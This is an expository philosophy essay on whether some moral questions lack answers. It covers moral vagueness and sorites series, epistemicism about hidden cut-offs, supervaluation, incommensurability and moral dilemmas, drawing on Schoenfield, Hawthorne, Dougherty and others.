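# Vagueness, Incommensurable Values and Moral Dilemmas: Which Moral Questions Might Never Have an Answer

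## What it means for a moral question to have no answer

A moral question is indeterminate when there is no fact about whether an act is right, not even one that nobody knows. Philosophers mainly consider three possible sources of moral indeterminacy. Moral words such as "permissible" may lack a sharp boundary, as "bald" and "tall" do. Values such as loyalty and justice may be impossible to rank against each other. And in some situations, called moral dilemmas, every option may be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these leaves a question without an answer, partly because such questions are difficult to distinguish from very hard ones that do have answers.

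### Three cases

A father, Darryl, is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a city park. He may let his attention wander for one second but not for five minutes, and it is unclear whether he may look away for 30 seconds, or 31, or 32. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes a series of diversions, each one second longer than the last, that runs from clearly permissible to clearly impermissible with no obvious cutoff. Philosophers call this a sorites series. The number of other adults in the park or the child's maturity may change which durations are doubtful, but specifying those details does not seem to eliminate the doubtful cases.

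During the Second World War a student came to the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre for advice. The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French Forces in England. But his father inclined towards collaboration, and his mother lived alone with the student and had no other consolation. Staying would certainly help her, while going might achieve nothing, since he could be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) considers where the student might look for guidance. The Christian command to love one's neighbour doesn't settle which neighbour comes first. Kant's rule against treating people as means seems to count against both choices, because if he stays he risks using the soldiers who fight on his behalf, and if he goes he risks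 using his mother. The student himself proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre objected that only staying could prove his love strong enough to make him stay, so he could not consult the feeling beforehand. He told the student, "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells the story because Sophie's conflict, unlike the student's, comes from a single duty. Her duty to save her child applies to each child with apparently equal force, whereas the student has two different duties, and we might hope to find that one outranks the other.

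### Four diagnoses of a hard question

Someone who finds the student's question hard may have any of four things in mind.

The student may lack a fact. He does not know whether he would ever reach England or do any good there, and some readers think this is the whole difficulty. In their view, he ought to go if he were certain to make a difference against the Germans and stay if he would make almost none. If the problem is ignorance, the question has an answer, and better information would reveal it. The missing fact could also be a moral one, such as how much a son owes his mother.

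The question may be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which course is right. Even if the student knew everything about the war and his mother, nothing would settle what he should do. Sartre's position is close to this, since he denied that any values exist before the choice, although he also thought that an option acquires its value when someone chooses it.

It may be a fact that neither course is better. Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, holds that a choice can remain hard even with full information about both alternatives, because there is no best option. The familiar case is two equally good options. *Hard Choices* (2017) defends a less familiar one, parity, in which two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good.

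It may instead be a fact that both courses are wrong. The student ought to stay and ought to go, and he can do either but not both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas adds the condition that neither duty overrides the other. Plato's example of a man who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind does not meet this condition. The man's duty to return the weapon conflicts with his duty to protect people from harm, but protecting people is plainly more important, and he can return the weapon later.

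Of these three, only indeterminacy in the strict sense leaves the question itself without an answer. If neither course is better, then "neither" is a true and complete answer to "Which is better?". If both are wrong, then the answer to both "Is it wrong to go?" and "Is it wrong to stay?" is "yes". But even a perfectly informed adviser could not tell the student the one right course in any of the three cases, which is why they all belong in the same inquiry.

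Some of them leave the student worse off than others. If neither course is better and both are permissible, his duty is to take one of them, and a moral theory that implies this provides most of the guidance it should. A theory that makes both courses wrong gives him two instructions that he cannot follow together. If a theory provides no way, even in principle, to determine what he should do, it leaves him without guidance, a failure that the philosopher Thomas E. Hill calls a "gap".

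Ignorance and indeterminacy are the easiest pair to confuse, and Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, separates them with two versions of one story. A voter may have promised, while drinking at a party, to support Mary for president of their political party, and has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In the original version, by Michael Smith and Frank Jackson, the voter cannot quite remember whether there was a promise. In Williams's version the voter remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous and the voter was a borderline case of being too drunk to make a promise. Even when all the facts about the evening are known, they do not settle whether the voter promised. If promises bind absolutely, the facts also do not settle whom the voter ought to support.

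The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas points out that not knowing which of two duties prevails is poor evidence that neither does. Darryl's hesitation at 33 seconds is equally poor evidence that there is nothing to know. Sophie's case is harder to explain as ignorance, because it makes no sense for a rule to override itself. But philosophers who reject dilemmas reply that Sophie has one duty, to save one child or the other, and they compare her to a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people. Few would accuse the swimmer of wrongdoing. If the comparison is fair, Sophie has no best option, but she does no wrong by choosing.

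### Borderline cases

A 33-second diversion is a borderline case of "permissible", which means the word neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply. Schoenfield deliberately uses "borderline case" without implying a cause, so that people who attribute the unclarity to ignorance, language or the world can agree on which cases they are arguing about.

Many cases are borderline only because we lack a better test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not by looking at him. His mother calculates his body mass index, which settles some cases but not others, and then tries a weight-for-height chart, which also leaves some cases unsettled. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle whether he is obese. Moral questions can also be borderline only because we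 lack a better test. For example, watching how fast a particular child can reach the road might settle whether Darryl may look away for 33 seconds, and if it does, the question was never indeterminate.

Vagueness can also arise when a term depends on several conditions and a case meets only some of them, even without small differences of degree. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty describes a person who has some but not all of the capacities that make someone morally responsible, such as rationality, self-governance and the ability to act on ethical reasons. We can see that this person is a borderline case without using a scale of responsibility. Comparisons can be borderline too. If one man has 1,000 hairs spread across his head and another has 1,500 clustered above his ears, it seems vague which of them is balder. If "balder" can be vague, perhaps "morally better" can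 be too.

How much of morality this affects depends partly on the moral theory. Schoenfield mentions two theories that would escape. One tells people always to maximise pleasure, assuming it is never vague which outcome contains the most. The other ranks acts as better or worse without using words like "permissible". Williams doubts that the amount of pleasure in an outcome is always so exact, and also describes how vagueness can enter a perfectly precise moral code. Suppose the code contains a rule about keeping promises, and a parent promises the family not to work at the weekend. "Work" and "weekend" are vague, so it may be vague whether the parent has broken the promise. However, vagueness about a promise need not make it vague what someone ought to do. A moral code could include a rule that a promise lapses whenever it is a borderline case of promising. What the voter ought to do would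 then be determinate even though it is indeterminate whether the voter promised.

If it is unclear where permissible diversions end, it is normally just as unclear where the unclear cases begin. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. An adviser who tells Darryl that everything between 30 and 40 seconds is borderline has replaced one suspicious boundary with two. Some philosophers think the repetition is an illusion and point out that nobody in ordinary life talks about "borderline borderline cases". Others reply that the phrase is meaningful but people avoid it because it is confusing.

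### Ideal reflection and the all-knowing speaker

Ideal reflection is reasoning about values with full information, no errors and as much time as the reasoner needs. Nobody can carry it out, but what people would value at the end of it, which may differ from what they want now, can serve as a standard. Proposals for coherent extrapolated volition use such idealized values to define a goal for an AI system. A goal defined this way is undefined wherever the reasoning would reach no verdict, so anyone who proposes one needs to know whether there would be a verdict. The question is of practical interest to developers. In *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, rickmossart quotes the AI company Anthropic on the possibility of "some kind of privileged basin of consensus" among humanity's moral traditions.

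Consensus among ideal reasoners would not be enough to show that a question has an answer. Dougherty takes up a point from Russ Shafer-Landau about idealized judges who face a vague ethical question. Instead of disagreeing forever, the judges might simply agree that the question is vague, just as people who look at a one-year-old cat soon agree that it is a borderline case of a kitten. Ideal judges reflecting on Darryl's 33 seconds might likewise all agree that the case is borderline, which would leave Darryl without a verdict.

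What counts as "full information" is also unclear. The voter who remembers every word has full information about the party, but not about the promise if there is a further fact about whether those words made one. Epistemicists, who hold that vague words have exact cut-offs that we cannot know, think there is such a fact. If they are right, a reflector who knew all the physical and psychological facts might still not know where "promise" stops applying, and would wrongly conclude that the question has no answer.

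A stricter test rules out that possibility. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes describes ontic vagueness, or vagueness in the world itself, as vagueness that "would remain even if we spoke a perfect language and were omniscient", and Schoenfield adopts her definition. A perfect language contains all and only the words needed to describe completely and accurately how things fundamentally are. If the world itself is vague, that language will include some vague words, because precise words alone would misdescribe the world.

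The two halves of the test identify different sources of Darryl's trouble, so it helps to apply them one at a time. First, we make him all-knowing but leave him speaking English. If his trouble was ignorance of any kind, including ignorance of a hidden cut-off, this ends it. If the trouble remains, we also give him the perfect language. If that ends it, the trouble was semantic vagueness, because the use of "permissible" in English had never settled whether the word covers 33 seconds. If he still finds the matter unsettled, the vagueness lies in morality itself.

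Ideal reflection resembles the first step more than the second. People reflect on their values using the concepts they have, and unlimited time and freedom from error would not by themselves give them a perfect language. So semantic vagueness could leave an ideal reflector without a verdict, even though a speaker of the perfect language would find every question settled.

Lee criticizes this test in *From Indeterminacy in a Fundamental Theory to Fundamental Indeterminacy?*, accepting that the idea of indeterminacy in fundamental reality makes sense but objecting to how Barnes argues that it exists. One of Barnes's examples is whether two cups together make up a third object. David Chalmers had suggested that nothing about the world settles this, so not even God could find evidence to decide it. Barnes takes such examples as a reason to accept that reality is indeterminate in that respect.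 Lee finds two other responses more natural. If a theory meant to describe everything fundamental leaves a fundamental question undecided, the theory may be incomplete. If the theory is complete, there may have been no real question, and some habit of language or thought may have made it look as though there was.

Both responses also apply to ethics. The first is a warning against treating a gap in the best available moral theory as if an all-knowing speaker had stayed silent. The second is less comfortable for Darryl than for someone wondering about cups, because Darryl has to look up at some moment, although having to act does not show that the question has an answer.

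Ignorance, language and the world may not be the only possible explanations of indeterminacy. Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, notes that nobody has proved that they are, and that a single case might involve both language and the world. Indeterminacy can also occur without a sorites series. For example, some philosophers think there is not yet a fact about whether a sea battle will take place tomorrow, and this has nothing to do with small steps. Similarly, there may be no fact about what Sartre's student ought to do, even if no series of small steps connects his options.

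### Sharpenings

Even when a question has no answer, we may still be able to say something definite about it. The usual way to work out what we can say is supervaluation, which Fine (1975) developed in detail in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. A sharpening is one admissible way of making a vague word completely exact. It has to respect the clear cases, so on every sharpening of "permissible", it is impermissible for Darryl to look away for five minutes. A claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if it is false on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

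Suppose there are just three sharpenings of "permissible" in Darryl's case. They put the longest permissible diversion at 30, 35 and 40 seconds.

| Claim | Cut-off 30 | Cut-off 35 | Cut-off 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds is permissible | true | true | true | definitely true |
| 33 seconds is permissible | false | true | true | indeterminate |
| 38 seconds is permissible | false | false | true | indeterminate |
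| 33 seconds is permissible or 33 seconds is not permissible | true | true | true | definitely true |
| If 38 seconds is permissible, so is 33 | true | true | true | definitely true |
| 38 seconds is permissible and 33 is not | false | false | false | definitely false |

A claim that is true on some sharpenings and false on others is indeterminate, however many there are on each side. The claim about 33 seconds is true on two of the three sharpenings and the claim about 38 seconds on only one, but both are indeterminate, and the first is not twice as likely or twice as true as the second.

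The fourth row is the surprising one because it has the form "A or B" and is definitely true, although neither A nor B is definitely true. Every sharpening makes one half true, but not always the same half. The second half is true with the cut-off at 30, and the first half is true with the cut-off at 35 or 40. If the vagueness is genuine, there is no fact about which half is true, whereas a coin that has landed has one side facing up even if nobody has looked at it.

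Fine's argument for treating vague claims this way uses a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indeterminate. Adding a third truth value, "indefinite", and calculating the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts doesn't work, because two compounds can have different values even when all their parts are indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, since it only repeats an indefinite claim, but "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, since nothing can be both. Likewise, "The blob is pink or the blob is pink" is indefinite, but "The blob is pink or the blob is red" is true, since any sharpening that moves the blob out of pink moves it into red. Sharpenings account for these differences because each one moves the boundaries of pink and red together.

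On every sharpening, some diversion is the longest that Darryl may permissibly take, so "There is a longest permissible diversion" is definitely true, although no particular length is definitely the longest. Critics find this evasive because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a cut-off and then explains that there isn't really one. Timothy Williamson raises a related difficulty about truth. Ordinarily, to call a sentence true is just to assert it. If truth on every sharpening were truth in that ordinary sense, then "33 seconds is permissible or it is not" could be true only if one of its halves were true, and the indeterminacy would vanish. The supervaluationist can avoid this clash by using "definitely true" for truth on every sharpening, but that leaves ordinary truth unexplained.

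The method is compatible with different accounts of where vagueness comes from. Fine regarded vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, and the sharpenings as ways of completing a word's meaning. An epistemicist can read the same table as a list of places where the hidden cut-off might be, and someone who thinks morality itself is vague can read it as a list of ways the moral facts could be made exact.

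It does, however, give the diagnoses different consequences. Suppose every sharpening of "better" fixes how much devotion to one's mother counts against service to one's country. Some sharpenings favour staying, the rest favour going, and none makes the two exactly equal. Then "Either staying is better or going is better" is definitely true, but it is indeterminate which of the two is better. If instead the student has no best option, the same sentence is definitely false, because each half is false on every sharpening. Philosophers call options incommensurate when neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equally good. The student's options could fit that description on either account, and he would probably feel the same hesitation. If Sophie's case is a true dilemma, "She ought to save the one child" and "She ought to save the other" are both definitely true, although she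 cannot do both.

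## Whether moral cut-offs exist but are hidden

A sorites series can be turned into an argument that starts from an obvious truth, proceeds by steps that each seem correct, and ends in an obvious falsehood. Epistemicists think one of the steps is mistaken because, somewhere in the series, a single extra life or second makes the difference between a wrong act and a permissible one, though we cannot find out where. If they are right, borderline moral questions have answers.

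### Two moral series

Schoenfield considers amputating one person's arm to save other people. It is impermissible to do this to save one life and permissible to do it to save a billion. The argument goes as follows:

1. It is impermissible to amputate a person's arm to save one life.
2. For every number n, if it is impermissible to amputate an arm to save n lives, it is impermissible to amputate one to save n + 1 lives.
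3. Therefore, it is impermissible to amputate an arm to save a billion lives.

Getting from one life to a billion takes 999,999,999 uses of the second premise. Each use seems plausible, since it is hard to believe, for example, that 4,017 lives are too few and 4,018 are enough.

Dougherty has a series that runs the other way, from permissible to impermissible. A human zygote grows in an artificial incubator, and someone has to choose between ending its life and ending a cat's:

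1. It is permissible to end the life of the single-cell zygote rather than the cat's.
2. If it is permissible to end the developing human's life rather than the cat's at one moment, it is still permissible a millisecond later.
3. The zygote develops continuously into a three-year-old child.
4. Therefore, it is permissible to end the life of a three-year-old child rather than a cat's.

A series of small steps can seem to lead from a plausible moral claim to an absurd one. *Moral Vagueness* (Constantinescu, 2014) takes an example from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. If it is wrong to take 5,000 millilitres of someone's blood for tests, then it seems wrong to take 4,999, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that it is wrong to take even one. Another argument starts with a duty to give £10 a month to charity and adds a penny at a time until the donor has a duty to give away everything.

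The same reasoning also works backwards. If saving a billion lives justifies taking an arm, then presumably saving one fewer does too, and so on down to a single life. So anyone who accepts the clear cases at both ends and every small step between them ends up with a contradiction.

### What each way out costs

An absolutist about bodily harm might accept the conclusion and say that no number of lives justifies the amputation. But absolutism is harder to believe when the harm is one person's mild discomfort, and nobody wants to accept the conclusion about the child. People who give up absolutism but still think some acts are wrong even when they do more good need a threshold at which the good becomes large enough to justify them. Schoenfield reports Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander's complaint that any such threshold would be unacceptably arbitrary.

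We could reject the first premise instead. Some people think a life is worth more than an arm, so saving even one life justifies the amputation. They avoid this series, but they would face another if the amputation cured headaches instead of saving lives.

Rejecting the second premise seems the natural choice, but in classical logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "or", "every" and "some", it implies that there is a cut-off. If it is false that every step holds, then some step fails, which means that for some number n, n lives are too few to justify the amputation and n + 1 are enough. To deny that there is any such n is to assert the second premise again. Many people would nevertheless like to reject the premise without admitting that there is a cut-off. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes the usual picture of a vague concept as a blurred shadow, with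 a hazy band between the cases it covers and the cases it does not. This picture conflicts with classical logic because it makes the second premise false without there being a point at which impermissible amputations become permissible.

The remaining option is to change the logic. Intuitionists accept fewer rules of inference than classical logicians, and they do not infer "some step fails" from "not every step holds". They can therefore reject the second premise without accepting a cut-off. But people rely on this rule of inference far beyond ethics, and anyone who gives it up has to say which rules should replace it.

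### The argument for a hidden line

Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, derives a cut-off for Darryl, the father in the park, from two facts that hardly anyone would dispute:

1. Darryl may look away for one second.
2. He may not look away for 300 seconds.
3. So it is false that, for every n, if he may look away for n seconds, he may look away for n + 1. (Otherwise 299 small steps would make 300 seconds permissible.)
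4. So there is a number n such that he may look away for n seconds but not for n + 1.

This derivation does not use the words "sharp", "precise" or "definitely", so disputes about their meaning do not affect it. Hawthorne adds that no human is in a position to know which n it is. Anyone who doubts this can repeat the argument with nanoseconds. It follows that there is a moral truth we cannot know.

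Supervaluationists also accept the fourth line, but they don't accept that any particular number is definitely the cut-off. Epistemicists think that a particular number is the cut-off, say 33, and that the sentence "Darryl may look away for 33 seconds" is simply true or false.

Epistemicism holds that vague words have exact cut-offs that we cannot know, which many people find incredible. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, traces the difficulty to what this implies about language. We use words like "bald" carelessly, and it is hard to see how careless use could fix an exact number of hairs. Timothy Williamson, who has done most to popularise epistemicism, offers an explanation of why we could not know the number, but no way to calculate it.

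Suppose "bald" means having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp, and someone happens to say so. The remark is true, but people could easily have used the word slightly differently, and then it might have meant having fewer than 3,831. The speaker would have made the same remark and been wrong. A true belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge. Hawthorne calls this sensitivity of meaning to small changes in use "semantic plasticity". If "permissible" is semantically plastic, Darryl might guess correctly that the last permissible diversion is 33 seconds, but he could not know it.

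This explanation rests on the general principle that knowledge requires a margin for error. Constantinescu illustrates it with Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised his family a weekend without work. A patient, Ben, calls in distress. It is clearly permissible for Abe to spend an hour with him and clearly wrong to spend the whole day. Suppose the limit is exactly four hours. Abe cannot distinguish a stay of that length from one a nanosecond longer. If he were entitled to claim, at the limit, that he knew his stay was permissible, he would be equally entitled to claim it a nanosecond later, when it would be false. So he does not know it at the limit either. The cases in which he knows that staying is permissible must be some distance from the cases in which it is wrong.

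Suppose, for illustration, that Darryl's limit is 33 seconds and knowledge requires a margin of three seconds. He can know that 30 seconds is permissible, because 33 still is, and that 37 is impermissible, because 34 already is. From 31 to 36 seconds, every case has a right answer, but he can't know what it is. According to the epistemicist, these are the borderline cases.

Constantinescu's version relies on Abe's inability to tell two lengths of time apart. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Darryl could use a stopwatch, and in the amputation series anyone can tell 4,017 lives from 4,018. In those cases, we cannot tell the property that "permissible" picks out from the very similar properties it would have picked out if we had spoken a little differently. Semantic plasticity therefore explains most of our ignorance. It also separates vagueness from other kinds of ignorance. For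 example, our ignorance of how many stars there are is not due to small changes in how we use the word "star".

A moral line might also be hidden because it is the boundary of a natural kind. Dougherty compares moral words to "orangutan", which may refer to a natural kind whose exact boundary biologists could never discover. If morality has a single natural boundary of this sort, "permissible" might keep referring to it even when usage changes slightly. Hawthorne and Schoenfield agree that our ignorance of the boundary would then be ordinary ignorance and not vagueness, but either way Darryl's question would have an answer.

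### A nanosecond that makes an act wrong

If there is a line, some acts on opposite sides of it are almost identical. Dougherty supposes that a certain number of milliseconds of pleasure is just enough to compensate someone for a broken toe. An act that breaks someone's toe may be permissible if it also gives them that much pleasure, but wrong if it gives them one millisecond less. A difference that small can hardly be very important. Dougherty concludes that if the epistemicist is right, the difference between permissible and impermissible acts matters less than we usually think. The philosopher Theodore Sider made the same point earlier about vague words in general.

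Constantinescu illustrates the objection by imagining Mia, who wakes up able to detect every moral difference. She knows exactly when Abe's time with his patient runs out. She praises him if he leaves a nanosecond before that limit and blames him if he leaves a nanosecond after it, which seems unjust. Constantinescu explains the injustice as a violation of a principle of proportion, under which two things can differ greatly in their moral properties only if they also differ greatly in the natural properties on which the moral ones depend.

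Hawthorne thinks the principle is too strong. Fifty perfectly flat tabletops are almost physically identical to fifty with vanishingly small imperfections, but only the first fifty are perfectly flat. An even stronger principle, that we should never treat nearly indistinguishable people differently, is itself a sorites premise. Applied repeatedly, it would require the same treatment at both ends of any series.

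Mia may also be wrong to react so differently. Hawthorne points out that Darryl does not know in either case whether he is acting permissibly. If he only just acts permissibly, he deserves little credit for it, and if he only just acts impermissibly, that is less bad than knowingly doing wrong. His general tendency to pay attention may be the same in both cases.

The amount of praise or blame that fits an act might even change smoothly while its permissibility changes all at once. Hawthorne compares this to a homeowner who improves a humdrum kitchen over several years. At some point a small improvement makes it fantastic. Although the homeowner has always wanted a fantastic kitchen, it would be odd to think that this improvement called for a sudden jump in pride. Hawthorne is inclined to treat words like "evil" the same way, but admits that there is no conclusive argument for doing so.

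This is a good defence of a hidden cut-off, but accepting it means conceding most of what Dougherty and Sider wanted, since not much depends on which side of the cut-off Darryl's 33 seconds are on.

Hawthorne also replies that classical logic alone implies the tiny difference, so supervaluationists must accept it too. That seems only partly right. Supervaluationists agree that there is a last permissible second but deny that anyone, however well informed, could identify it. Epistemicists must allow that someone like Mia could, and so must explain why that second should matter to her.

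### Duties that nobody can know

If moral cut-offs are hidden, some duties are hidden too. Someone who has promised to be at a restaurant at seven may have to pay for a taxi to get there on time. If epistemicism is true, there is an exact fare, to the cent, above which the promise no longer requires them to take the taxi. Dougherty doubts that any amount of reflection could reveal that fare. Several philosophers, including Bernard Williams and Judith Jarvis Thomson, hold that moral facts must be able to guide action, but a fact that nobody can know seems unable to guide anyone.

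Constantinescu does not think this defeats the epistemicist, because people often have to act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge. A man who believes his limit is $35.41 can act on that belief. The deeper problem is that if the four-hour limit gives Abe a reason to leave, that reason should be able to justify his leaving, at least once his reasoning has improved as far as possible. But if the margin for error remains however well he reasons, he could never use that reason. Constantinescu finds the idea of a reason that could not be anyone's reason close to empty.

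How serious this is depends on how far an ideal reasoner's abilities exceed ours, because that determines whether ideal reflection would settle a borderline case. Constantinescu considers the reply that a perfect moral reasoner would be like Mia and simply see where the line falls. Williamson's view allows something similar, since he attributes the ignorance only to creatures with powers like ours. Hawthorne adds that a superior being could just tell Darryl not to look away for so long, in which case the duty would be unknowable only to people without such help.

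Hawthorne's main reply is that critics of unknowable duties underestimate what they are rejecting. The existence of an unknowable truth about Darryl followed from a few platitudes and standard rules of inference, so critics who accept the platitudes must give up some of the rules. Neither Dougherty nor Constantinescu proposes replacements for them.

We can also respond sensibly to facts we cannot know. Darryl can know there is a significant chance that 35 seconds is too long, worry about it, and look up sooner to be safe. This works well because he loses almost nothing by looking up early. This caution would be less help to Sartre's student, who might be doing wrong whether he stays or goes.

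### The survey and the neighbouring community

Schoenfield's main objection is to moral realists, who think that moral facts are part of the structure of the world and do not depend on what we think or say. In Schoenfield's example, Cheryl is pregnant, and she and her partner would prefer not to have the child, partly because they would miss a holiday with friends. They agonise over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible for such reasons. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are experts in the philosophy of language, study the data and are relieved to conclude that the word covers their case on any reading consistent with the data. But surely facts about how a community uses a word cannot settle whether the abortion is permissible.

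Schoenfield objects that, if the epistemicist is right, Cheryl could discover what she may do by studying how people talk. This is different from objecting that epistemicism makes morality depend on usage. If English speakers had used "permissible" differently, the word would have referred to a different property, but the same abortions would have been permissible.

According to Hawthorne, this misunderstands Williamson. Williamson thinks our ignorance of the cut-off is deeper than ignorance of survey results, so a survey could not reveal it. Meaning may depend entirely on how people use words and on their surroundings, but there is no procedure for calculating meaning from those facts, so the couple could know every fact in the folders and still not know where the line falls. Even if they learned which property "permissible" refers to, they would still have to find out whether this abortion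 has it.

A referee asked Hawthorne about a being who knows exactly how meaning depends on the physical facts. Such a being could tell Cheryl that "permissible" applies to her case. Hawthorne sees nothing absurd in Cheryl treating this as the answer if she trusts the being.

I expect many readers will still feel that something is wrong, and another of Schoenfield's arguments may help explain why. On one rival version of epistemicism, a kind of lottery determines which of many similar properties a vague word refers to. Schoenfield asks why the outcome of a lottery should motivate anyone to do or avoid anything. The same question arises if small accidents of usage have attached "permissible" to one property rather than to a nearly identical one. The answer may be too well hidden for a survey to find, but Cheryl can still ask why she should care about that property in particular.

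The last objection concerns disagreement. Schoenfield imagines a community called Liberal, whose members speak almost exactly as we do but confidently call a 50-second diversion permissible, while we confidently call it impermissible. If small differences in usage change what "permissible" refers to, both communities may be speaking truly about slightly different properties, and their apparent disagreement about how long a parent may look away is not real. Dougherty notes that some realists may accept this result, though many will insist that the disagreement is real.

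Hawthorne does not take up this objection. An epistemicist could reply that the misunderstanding affects only a narrow range of cases, since the communities agree about one second and about five minutes. The communities might also disagree about what to do, even if they do not contradict each other when they use the word "permissible". But a realist wanted them to disagree about a moral fact, and neither reply shows that they do. Wen has since proposed an account in which the reference of moral words does shift, meant to be acceptable to minimal moral realists.

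### Theories with no borderline cases

Some moral theories would avoid hidden cut-offs. Constantinescu mentions the strict Kantian, for whom the first lie makes a person dishonest. That cut-off is sharp and everyone can see it, at least if it is always clear what counts as a lie.

Schoenfield's two exceptions were hedonic utilitarianism, which maximises pleasure, and a purely scalar theory, which only ranks acts. If amounts of pleasure are exact, the utilitarian's cut-off in any series is the point where one total overtakes the other, and we might fail to find it only because the totals are hard to calculate. But the theory would need a precise answer to Dougherty's question of how many milliseconds of pleasure make up for a broken toe, and Williams doubted whether pleasure is always that exact.

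The scalar theory avoids vagueness only if its comparisons are exact. It doesn't need an account of when amputating an arm becomes permissible, but it does need an account of when amputating becomes better than refusing. Schoenfield suggests, later in the same paper, that "all things considered better than" has borderline cases in the amputation series.

The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013) that right and wrong come in degrees, so an act can be somewhat right and somewhat wrong when moral considerations conflict. We can adapt this view to the sorites. Suppose that amputating an arm to save one life is entirely wrong, that doing it to save a billion is entirely right, and that each additional life makes the act very slightly more right. Then no single life makes the whole difference between wrong and right, and the question "Is it right?" can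 be answered "partly" in the middle of the series.

This fits well with Hawthorne's suggestion that praise and blame might vary smoothly. But there would still seem to be a last amputation that is entirely wrong, and that boundary is as hard to find as the old one. Exact degrees are also suspect. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates calculates that the just man's life is 729 times as pleasant as the unjust man's, which Constantinescu finds comic because values like justice do not come in units. If the degrees are not exact, the gradualist must explain vagueness again. The theory also needs a rule for turning degrees into decisions, since whoever decides about the arm must either amputate it or not.

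Looking harder at the series cannot establish any of these theories. The series has a clear case at each end and a stretch in between where careful people cannot say whether the act is permissible. That is good evidence that "permissible" has borderline cases. But we would expect the same stretch whether the line is hidden, our use of the word has never settled where it falls, or morality itself has no line there, so making the steps smaller would not help us decide between these explanations. The survey and the community of Liberal do not favour an unsettled meaning over a hidden line either, because they are just as awkward for someone who thinks that usage fixes what "permissible" refers to but leaves the matter partly open.

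## Whether the vagueness lies in moral words or in morality

If no hidden line separates the permissible diversions from the impermissible ones, either the word "permissible" is vague or permissibility itself is. If only the word is vague, someone reflecting on their values could replace it with several exact words and answer every question stated in them without losing any moral fact. But if permissibility itself is vague, more exact language would not settle whether the borderline diversions are permissible.

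With colours, the vagueness seems to lie in our words, and that is not at all troubling. In 1924 James Hutton Kidd crossed two kinds of apple and got one so hard to classify that it is now known as Kidd's Orange Red. Schoenfield observes that even an apple enthusiast will not lie awake wondering whether it is red. Once we have measured how the skin reflects light, all that is left to settle is how English speakers use the word "red". People do lie awake over borderline moral questions, and they seem to be wondering about something other than how a word is used.

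### Schoenfield's argument by elimination

Schoenfield argues for a conditional claim: if a robust form of moral realism is true and some moral questions are vague, then the vagueness is in the world. A robust realist takes moral facts to be part of the structure of the world and also thinks that moral truths hold necessarily. Schoenfield rejects hidden cut-offs because the standard explanation of why we cannot find them makes reference depend on small facts about usage. The rest of the argument aims to rule out vagueness that lies only in language:

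1. If robust realism is true, a perfect language contains moral words, since a complete description of the world without them would leave out the moral facts.
2. So a realist who blames only language must hold that the moral words of a perfect language are exact.
3. Either small changes in how a community uses "permissible" change what the word refers to, or they do not.
4. If they do, people could settle moral questions by studying usage, which is absurd.
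5. If they do not, the best explanations of why they do not make the moral words of a perfect language vague as well.

Schoenfield offers no positive defence of vagueness in the world and leaves aside well-known arguments that it is impossible. A reader who accepts those arguments can reject vagueness in the world and instead either give up robust realism or deny that moral questions are ever vague.

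The third step separates what Schoenfield calls "shifty" and "rigid" accounts of reference. On a shifty account, the people of Liberal speak truly when they call a 50-second diversion permissible. Shifting reference seems right for "bald", but it brings back the problem of Cheryl's survey for "permissible". The survey would help her only because she already knows that the word refers to one of several very similar properties. A German speaker with no English who learned that "permissible" does not apply to this abortion would learn nothing about what is permissible, since for all she knows the word refers to zebras.

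Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons had already given another reason to doubt shifty accounts, a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud 2019) describes a version in which a twin community blames people for doing what it calls "wrong", as we do, but is laxer about amputating arms. Most of us would say that the twins mean the same thing by "wrong" and disagree with us about amputation. If they had a laxer standard for "bald", we would say they meant something slightly different by the word. Sud calls moral words "stable" because of this difference. The evidence is only an intuition about an imaginary community, but Schoenfield and Sud both accept it. They disagree about whether a stable word can be vague without the world being vague.

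A rigid account has to explain why moral words are stable when most vague words are not. One explanation is reference magnetism, the idea that words tend to refer to properties that mark real divisions in nature. "Electron" would still refer to electrons even if we sometimes misapplied it. But if one exact property were the most natural candidate for "permissible", the word would refer to it and would not be vague. So for the word to be vague, several candidates must tie as the most natural, such as those with cut-offs from 30 to 40 seconds.

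Suppose one community's usage rules out diversions of 35 to 40 seconds and leaves 30 to 35 open, while another's allows 30 to 35 and leaves 35 to 40 open. If usage can narrow the candidates, the account has become shifty and the survey problem returns. If it cannot, the word would stay vague even in a community whose members agreed without hesitation about every diversion. Schoenfield cannot see what else about the use of a language could make the word exact, and concludes that such an account puts the vagueness in morality. Magnetism was also supposed to pull words from less natural properties towards more natural ones, not to keep every equally natural property as a candidate despite a community's clear usage.

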